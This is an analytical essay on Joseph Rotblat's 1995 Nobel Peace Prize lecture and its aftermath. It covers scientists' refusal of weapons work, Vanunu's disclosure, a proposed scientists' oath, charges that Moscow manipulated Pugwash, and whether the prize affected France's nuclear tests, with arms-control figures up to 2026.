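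Bethe, who was 88 when he wrote it, felt intense relief that nobody had used nuclear weapons since the war, and horror that governments had built tens of thousands of them, a hundred times more than anyone at Los Alamos had imagined. He did not know whether nations would agree to stop, but thought that individual scientists could influence them "by withholding their skills". He called on scientists in all countries to stop developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones.

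Right after quoting Bethe, Rotblat said that if all scientists obeyed, there would be "no French scientists at Moruroa", the Pacific test site. Bethe had not named any country. Rotblat said there would also be no new warheads or poisons, and the arms race would be over.

That conclusion depends on the word "all", because a government needs only enough willing people. Suppose 100,000 people in a country have the necessary skills and a weapons project needs 1,000 of them. Even if 99 per cent refuse, the project can still fill every post. Each person can therefore reason that by refusing they would lose a job and change nothing.

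Scientists in some countries may also refuse while those in others carry on. Wolpert asked what people would think of Western scientists who had nobly declined to build the bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. Rotblat could not dismiss the question, because the same fear had led him to start work on the bomb in 1939. He might have answered that 1995 was different, because Bethe was asking people to stop making further weapons when tens of thousands already existed. A country whose scientists refused would therefore not have been defenceless.

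Refusing to work on weapons can have an effect even if only some scientists do it. A project may depend on a few specialists who are hard to replace, and a well-known scientist who refuses in public may persuade others. A scientist may also refuse simply to avoid sharing responsibility for the weapon, which is a good reason to leave a weapons laboratory even though it would not end an arms race.

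### Whistle-blowing and Mordechai Vanunu

Rotblat said that when governments or companies hide the purpose of research and mislead the public about it, scientists have a duty to expose it. He warned that the consequences for scientists who did so could be severe and gave the example of Mordechai Vanunu.

Vanunu was a technician who began working at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona in 1976. In 1986 he gave The Sunday Times photographs he had taken there. Hall (2026) recounts in *40 years later* that agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, drugged and abducted him on 30 September, days before the newspaper published the story. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. According to Amnesty International, he served the whole sentence, the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement. He was therefore still in isolation when Rotblat told the audience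 in Oslo that Vanunu had "suffered enough".

Israel released Vanunu in April 2004 but barred him from leaving the country or talking to foreigners. Hall wrote in September 2026 that both restrictions remained. According to the Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*, the high court rejected one of his petitions because the judges believed he knew further secrets that would endanger the state and wanted to reveal them.

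Vanunu's disclosure made Israel's nuclear weapons programme public but did not stop it. Israel still does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and according to SIPRI, it intensified construction at a new site at the Dimona centre in 2025.

His case also poses a problem for Wolpert, who thought that elected representatives should decide how to use science and that a scientist's special duty is to make the work and its possible applications public. In a secret weapons programme, nobody can perform that duty without breaking the law, as Vanunu did, and voters have no chance to decide while the programme stays secret.

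### A Hippocratic oath for scientists

Rotblat's last request to scientists in the lecture was for ethical guidelines, perhaps as a voluntary Hippocratic oath, which he thought would be especially valuable at the start of a career. He gave it only three sentences. Underwood's biography *Joseph Rotblat* traces the belief to Wertenstein, Rotblat's teacher in Warsaw, who taught him that scientists are always responsible for the consequences of their work.

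Others had proposed such oaths before. Smith (2007) recalls in *Hippocratic oath for scientists?* that the playwright Bertolt Brecht put the idea into *Life of Galileo*. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, notes that a London institute had circulated an oath for scientists and engineers by 1987. Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997) reports that Rotblat called for an oath again at a British Pugwash meeting in December 1997. He campaigned for one throughout 1999.

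By then he had the text of a pledge, which the American student branch of Pugwash had introduced. Graduates would promise to work for a better world, to consider the ethical implications of their work before acting, and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". Rotblat said that nobody who took the pledge could have a career related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On that reading, his own wartime work would have broken it. His reading also rules out more than Bethe's call, which leaves people free to dismantle weapons. Yet Rotblat praised a British Pugwash project on how the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston could help to verify a ban, and that work needs people who understand warheads.

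The pledge could not be enforced. Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999) reports that Rotblat acknowledged it would hardly be binding but hoped it would make young scientists think before they chose a field. He wanted universities to teach ethics first so that students understood what they were signing. Charles Gale, a physicist at McGill University in Montreal, shared his concern but said in the McGill Reporter's *At issue* (2000) that a pledge would achieve little. The comparison with medicine supports Gale, because physicists don't need a licence to practise, which doctors can lose if they harm patients.

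Rotblat wanted collective action as well as individual conscience. In June 1999, he told a student conference in San Diego that scientists' organisations also had to speak up (Rotblat, 1999, *Science and Humanity at the Turn of the Millennium*). That September, he proposed that committees of eminent scientists, under the national academies, examine research projects for long-term harm, much as hospital committees already reviewed studies involving patients (Rotblat, 1999, *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century*). He wanted to begin with genetic engineering, and he wanted the academies to agree on international criteria so that every country applied the same standards. He argued that scientists should restrain themselves because governments might otherwise cut their funds or impose clumsy rules.

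Committees of this kind would partly solve the problem of numbers. If funding required a committee's approval, the committee could stop a project even when plenty of people were willing to work on it, and criteria shared between countries would make it harder to move the project abroad. But governments fund weapons research and keep it secret, and they have little reason to submit it to an academy. The plan therefore suits open, civilian research much better than the nuclear weapons research that had led Rotblat to the subject.

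In 2007 the British government's chief scientific adviser, David King, issued a milder version of the idea as an ethical code for scientists. Smith quotes its instruction to "minimise and justify" harm to people, animals and the environment. A weapons designer could accept that wording, since it allows harm that the scientist can justify. Rotblat had by then asked more of his fellow Nobel laureates, arguing in *Beware the diabolical in the sublime* (Rotblat, 2001) that their prestige obliged them to speak out on public questions.

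### Why abolish war as well?

In his appeal to citizens, Rotblat conceded, like Sejersted, that eliminating nuclear weapons would not bring permanent safety, because the knowledge of how to make them would remain. Great powers in a serious conflict would be tempted to rebuild them. He still preferred a world without the weapons, because rebuilding would take considerable time and the two sides might settle their dispute first.

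The delay could also make a crisis worse. Whichever side finished first would briefly have the only nuclear weapons, so each would have reason to hurry, and perhaps to attack the other's factories. Defenders of deterrence can fairly say that a small, secure arsenal on each side is more stable than such a race. Rotblat did not discuss this danger in the lecture, but it strengthens his conclusion that only abolishing war would give lasting protection.

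Rotblat claimed that the nuclear states had already accepted the aim of ending war, since Article VI of the NPT calls for a treaty on general and complete disarmament. That overstates the commitment, because the article obliges members to pursue negotiations, and disarmament would not by itself stop countries from fighting.

Rotblat knew that people dislike giving up national sovereignty. He asked them to add a loyalty to mankind to their existing loyalties, from family to nation. He reasoned that people are loyal to groups that protect them, and that the whole species now needed protection. He expected faster travel and communications to help by making all nations neighbours. To show that the aim was not utopian, he pointed to the European Union, where war between members had become inconceivable, and proposed extending such regions to include the major powers. Peace within the EU is a real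 achievement, but most members were also under American nuclear protection, so it cannot show that integration alone kept the peace.

Holdren paid more attention to why people fight. He thought lasting peace was impossible while much of humanity lived in poverty, and cited estimates that a remedy would cost rich countries 10 to 20 per cent of their national product for several decades. He admitted that no government had seriously considered spending close to that much.

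### Where the proposals stand in 2026

The world now has fewer warheads than Rotblat expected to remain after START II, although that treaty never took effect. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 in January 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. This is about 70 per cent below the total his 1995 figures imply, but the decline may be ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that about 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI expects the total including retired warheads to start rising too, because countries are deploying new weapons faster and dismantling old ones more slowly.

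Governments have also made little progress in reducing the role of nuclear weapons. China declared a policy of no first use in 1964, but the nuclear states have never agreed to the joint no-first-use treaty that Rotblat proposed as a first step. They have not adopted Holdren's zero alert either, and between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads remain on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. New START, the last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range forces, expired in February 2026. In May, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

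Negotiators finished the CTBT in 1996, but it is still not in force. The CTBTO, which monitors compliance, counts 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, but the treaty needs ratification by 44 specific countries, and nine of those are missing. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. That restraint is now less secure, because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

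The closest thing to the universal convention Rotblat wanted is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 but binds only the countries that join it. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are joining. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the other NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American protection. The treaty's members called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). A speaker for an American research and advocacy group told them that the treaty had strengthened norms against nuclear weapons but had not put enough pressure on the states that own them (Arms Control Association, *Our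 Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, 2026).

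## How was the award received, and what followed from it?

The announcement surprised nearly everyone, including Rotblat. Unlike the names of the 1994 laureates, Yasser Arafat, Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Rabin, the 1995 names had not leaked in advance. *Peace prize winner* (Wilkie, 1995) reports that many people had expected the British prime minister, John Major, to win. As Rotblat walked from Pugwash's London office to a news conference, bystanders asked the reporters behind him who he was. He wondered aloud who would have expected the prize to go to "a little man like myself" and a movement the public did not know.

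Rotblat immediately used the attention to condemn the French nuclear tests, which he called "an outrage". He hoped the prize would be a message to the Chinese as well as the French. He had already written to Chirac in September to protest. He told Reuters that he could see no tactical reason for the tests, and that France probably wanted to make its bomb a little better or develop a new type. His guess had some basis. EBSCO's *France Resumes Nuclear Testing* says that France was then working on a new submarine-launched missile and on computer simulations of how its weapons would perform. Rotblat also criticised Major for keeping British nuclear weapons, which he said brought prestige but no security.

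### Reactions in Paris and elsewhere

The French government congratulated Rotblat but avoided answering his criticism. In press reports that Faleomavaega reprinted, Foreign Ministry spokesman Jacques Rummelhardt said that France wanted disarmament too, but "in security", and that French policy aimed to establish that security. Prime Minister Alain Juppé rejected appeals to stop testing and said the award would not affect policies that France had adopted "for reasons of national interest".

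Pierre Lellouche, a member of parliament who had advised Chirac on strategic affairs, said he was "perfectly scandalised" that the committee had honoured an organisation which, he said, the Soviets had openly manipulated, and had done so during the row over France's nuclear tests. A commentator on the French channel La Chaîne Info thought a prize for Greenpeace could hardly have hurt French diplomacy more.

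Opponents of the tests were pleased for the same reason. Australia's Foreign Ministry applauded Rotblat's remark about the Chinese and said it strengthened the case for the CTBT. Australia already planned to seek a condemnation of testing at the Commonwealth summit in November, and was lobbying with Japan and New Zealand for a UN resolution. Faleomavaega, whose constituents live in the South Pacific, praised the award in the US House of Representatives on 17 October and hoped that France would cancel its tests immediately. *The man who disowned his brainchild* (Wilkie and Connor, 1995) reported that Poland's Foreign Ministry greeted the prize "with great satisfaction", partly because Rotblat was "a son of Polish soil".

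Several of Rotblat's colleagues thought the committee had taken too long. Maurice Wilkins, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of the structure of DNA, called the award long overdue. Adam Rotfeld, the director of SIPRI, which Rotblat had helped to found, said he had often asked himself why Rotblat had not won before. The eleven speakers that Science for Peace's *Nobel Peace Prize 1995* lists for a celebration in Toronto on 2 November also had ties to Rotblat, since all were Pugwash members.

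Some of the praise overstated Pugwash's role. Wilkie and Connor repeated a suggestion that Pugwash scientists had resolved the Cuban missile crisis by telling Moscow that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. In fact, President Kennedy's brother Robert gave the Soviet ambassador that assurance.

*A reminder of responsibility* (1995), an editorial in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, supported the award less warmly, describing it as belated recognition rather than the celebration of a great triumph. It placed Pugwash's best years in the late 1950s and early 1960s and claimed that the conferences had "lapsed into oblivion" by the 1970s. That is too harsh, since Pugwash was running regular workshops on nuclear forces in Europe in the early 1980s. But in 1987 the physicist Frank Barnaby had also thought that Pugwash was beginning to fade (Barnaby, in *The Pugwash Conference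 Turns 30*).

### The charge of Soviet manipulation

Lellouche's accusation had a long history in the United States. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that Americans rarely paid attention to Pugwash, and when they did, they usually accused it of communist sympathies. A Senate subcommittee's staff published an analysis of the conferences in 1961, and The Wall Street Journal ran a hostile article three days after the award. Europeans were generally more relaxed. Bob Kroon, a journalist who had covered Pugwash from Geneva, told the Los Angeles Times that Americans may have seen its members as "misguided liberals" for talking to Soviets and Cubans.

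Eric Breindel, the editorial-page editor of the New York Post, set out the charges in detail in the Washington Examiner's *Pugwashing the Truth* (1995), which first ran in The Weekly Standard. He began with the founders. Russell was an "America-hater", Joliot-Curie was a prominent communist, and Rotblat had left Los Alamos largely because the thought of a bomb aimed at the Soviets distressed him. Breindel was therefore not surprised that Pugwash always sided with Moscow, and he gave three examples from the 1980s:

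- In 1981 Pugwash's governing council condemned Israel for bombing Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and made light of Israel's fears.
- In 1982 Pugwash met in Warsaw under martial law. The council refused to move the conference, or to issue a statement dissociating Pugwash from the repression.
- Pugwash campaigned against Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, using the same argument as Gorbachev. Breindel believed that the plan had helped to convince Gorbachev that the Cold War was lost.

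He added that Rotblat and Pugwash had shown no interest in celebrating the end of the Cold War.

Breindel conceded that only Soviet documents or surviving participants could reveal whether Moscow had created or nurtured Pugwash. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who thought that most members might simply have been dupes, "unwitting tools of the Kremlin". Gaffney's charge requires much less evidence. Scientists could oppose missile defence on its merits or on Moscow's orders, so shared positions cannot show that Moscow controlled Pugwash. Better evidence would be who chose the participants and what Pugwash did when Moscow wanted something else.

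The Soviet government controlled its own side. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), which introduces archival studies of Pugwash in six countries, reports that officials in China and Czechoslovakia picked scientists for political reliability, gave them instructions and questioned them when they came home. Soviet authorities strongly influenced which Czechoslovaks could attend. Rotblat (1998) admitted in a lecture that a few of the Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, though he thought most were genuine scientists and behaved as such.

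Western participants were not always independent either. The historian John Krige, one of the reviewers in Evangelista and colleagues, points out that Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the US president, needed no instructions because the government could rely on him to present its thinking. Soviet hardliners suspected Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

Moscow did not control Pugwash as a whole. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* counts only five scientists from communist countries among the 22 at the first conference. Russell had worked closely with Joliot-Curie on the manifesto, but insisted on keeping the conferences separate from the communist-led scientists' federation that Joliot-Curie headed. The organisers also broke with Cyrus Eaton, their first patron, as Pugwash entered its third year, because his peace campaigning had come to look pro-Soviet.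 None of this is conclusive, since a Soviet front would also have wanted to look neutral.

Events in 1969 are stronger evidence that the committee running Pugwash did not take orders from Moscow. The Czechoslovak group implored the committee not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country at a meeting that year. The committee refused, and the Czechoslovaks' participation ended bitterly. A committee under Moscow's orders would have welcomed the request as an excuse to drop the subject.

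Kraft and colleagues conclude that Soviet attempts to influence debates about peace and arms control are well documented, but that their effect is "far from clear". But these studies mostly stop in the 1970s, and Breindel's examples come from the 1980s, for which Pugwash's own newsletters are better evidence.

Breindel described a ten-point condemnation of Israel's raid on Osirak, but the statement that Pugwash (1981) printed in its October newsletter is a single paragraph, so he may have had another document in mind. The council deplored the attack on the "experimental" reactor, "whatever Israel's perception of a threat to its security", and urged all the governments concerned to accept international inspection and a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. That "whatever" is as dismissive as Breindel thought. But the UN Security Council, including the United States, had condemned the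 raid unanimously in June, so this was hardly a distinctively Soviet opinion. Breindel's complaint that Pugwash did not revisit its statement after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how hard Iraq had been trying to build a bomb, is stronger.

The Warsaw conference, held from 26 to 31 August 1982, is more damaging. A month earlier, some 2,000 people were still interned, including Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union, according to Hansard (1982). Martin Kaplan, the director-general of Pugwash, explained in its April newsletter (Pugwash, 1982) why the council had decided to go ahead. The council thought that choosing venues by the character of the host government would defeat the purpose of Pugwash, which was to keep opponents talking, especially in a crisis. It also denied that meeting in a country meant condoning its regime. The Polish group had promised free discussion,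 free access for the press and visas for everyone invited.

The council had also been reluctant to abandon a meeting in the West. In 1981 Canada refused visas to two Soviet scientists just before the conference in Banff, and the council protested publicly but went ahead with the meeting.

This is a reasonable defence of meeting in Warsaw, but it does not explain why the council could not also have criticised martial law there, as some members evidently wanted. Participants had discussed the subject privately at meetings the previous winter, but that did nothing to stop the Polish government from using the conference. The covering letter to Pugwash's *The Dangers of Nuclear War* (1982) shows that Poland's ambassador had the conference's declaration on nuclear war circulated as an official document of the international Committee on Disarmament. Ninety-seven Nobel laureates had joined the declaration.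 Writing on Pugwash notepaper that September, Kaplan called Warsaw "a bruising but necessary affair" and complained about a hostile column in The New York Times.

Kaplan's April editorial also supports the critics' case. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had just announced a halt to new deployments of medium-range missiles, along with some reductions. Kaplan hinted that Pugwash's workshops had helped bring this about, and he criticised NATO for its negative response. He did not mention NATO's obvious objection that the Soviet SS-20 missiles were already in place and the American missiles meant to counter them were not.

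On missile defence, the charge is wrong about who influenced whom. Gorbachev and Pugwash did use the same argument in the 1980s, but the Soviets had learned it from Americans. Evangelista and colleagues explain that Soviet participants did not at first accept that missile defences could be dangerous. American scientists worked hard to persuade them that each side had to remain able to retaliate, and that both should therefore limit their defences. Both governments later accepted such limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The Pugwash council was urging them to keep that treaty in 1981, two years before Reagan announced his missile defence plan.

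Breindel's last complaint is wrong, because Rotblat praised Gorbachev on the day of the award for having had the courage to end the Cold War. The US government had also stopped treating Pugwash as an enemy by then. Physics Today quoted a friendly message that President George H. W. Bush had sent to Pugwash's 1989 conference.

Pugwash was sometimes useful to Moscow, most clearly in 1982, and its members from communist countries answered to their governments. But the scientists who ran it made decisions that Moscow disliked, and some of their supposedly Soviet opinions were ones they had held before the Soviets adopted them.

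### Did the prize affect the French tests?

France acted as Juppé had said it would, exploding its third device on 27 October 1995, two weeks after the announcement. This was 26 days after the second test, the same interval as between the first two, so the prize did not cause even a short delay. The fourth test followed on 21 November and the fifth on 27 December, with the Nobel ceremony between them. The sixth and largest, of about 120 kilotons, came on 27 January 1996.

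The third test drew a formal protest from Australia and criticism from Japan and Belgium, while Russia noted it "with regret". Major, whom many had expected to win the peace prize, defended the test, although the committee had used the prize to protest against French testing. According to The Independent's *Major praises Chirac's N-test defiance*, he told Le Monde that a nuclear power whose best scientists say it needs more tests may not have much choice. He also doubted that criticising France was the best way to achieve a test ban. Britain was trying to build closer military ties with France at the time, and Major was about to receive Chirac for talks.

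Within a month of the sixth test, France declared that it had achieved its goals, dropped the last two of its eight planned tests, and ended its testing programme. Chirac had said from the start that this series would be the last, so the prize cannot explain why France stopped testing. At most, it might help explain why he ended the series two tests early.

EBSCO credits criticism, protests and boycotts for that. These began well before the prize, which was a minor embarrassment by comparison. An August poll found that 63 per cent of the French opposed the tests. After the first explosion, rioters in Tahiti caused millions of dollars of damage, several Pacific states broke off relations, and 12,000 protesters stormed a French cultural centre in Berlin. Consumers in the region boycotted French wine, and a French aircraft manufacturer lost a $370 million Australian contract.

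Protest may not be the explanation either, because French scientists may have got the data they needed from six tests. A government would say so even if it had given in to pressure, but France kept testing through the worst of the protests in September and October, which makes the claim a little easier to believe.

China, the other target of the protest, tested twice more, in June and July 1996, and then stopped as well. By then the CTBT negotiations were nearly over, and France and China both signed the treaty that September.

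### Pugwash and Rotblat after the prize

Pugwash's half of the prize was worth about $500,000. When reporters asked what would happen to the money, Rotblat said he hadn't really thought about it, then pointed to his cramped, cluttered office and told them to look around. The sum mattered to an organisation that had started on what he called a "shoestring" budget, but it was not enough to change the scale of its work. Invested at 4 per cent, it would earn $20,000 a year, much less than a large international conference costs.

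National groups found the publicity useful, and according to Science for Peace, the Canadian group used it to call on its government to press the nuclear powers publicly for a disarmament programme. The fame did not last. Evangelista writes that Pugwash was "hardly a household word" when it won, and a recent book, *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, describes it in almost the same terms. It credits Pugwash with a significant reputation for its size, but only a modest impact on world politics.

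Pugwash's agenda was already expanding before the prize. It had discussed poverty and inequality by the mid-1960s and issued a declaration on the environment in 1988, and the Los Angeles Times dated its interest in population and other global problems to the collapse of communism. Soon after the ceremony, Kreeger reported in *Nobel Peace Prize Signals New Beginning For Pugwash* that members saw the award as a fresh start, with nuclear disarmament still their main concern but many more subjects on the programme.

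The award probably made more difference to Rotblat than to Pugwash. He already had honours, including the Albert Einstein Peace Prize in 1992, but few people outside arms control knew his name. Journalists could now identify him by the prize. When Physics World covered his call for a scientists' oath in 1997, the headline identified him only as a "Nobel Prize winner". Australia's government appointed him to the Canberra Commission, a panel it set up in November 1995 to propose steps to eliminate nuclear weapons, though it probably created the panel more because of the French nuclear tests than because of the prize.

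Rotblat, whom the United States had barred from entering until 1964, used his first day as a laureate in 1995 to criticise the British prime minister. He gave up the presidency of Pugwash in 1997 and was knighted in 1998, according to Portside. He kept campaigning into his nineties and died in August 2005, aged 96.
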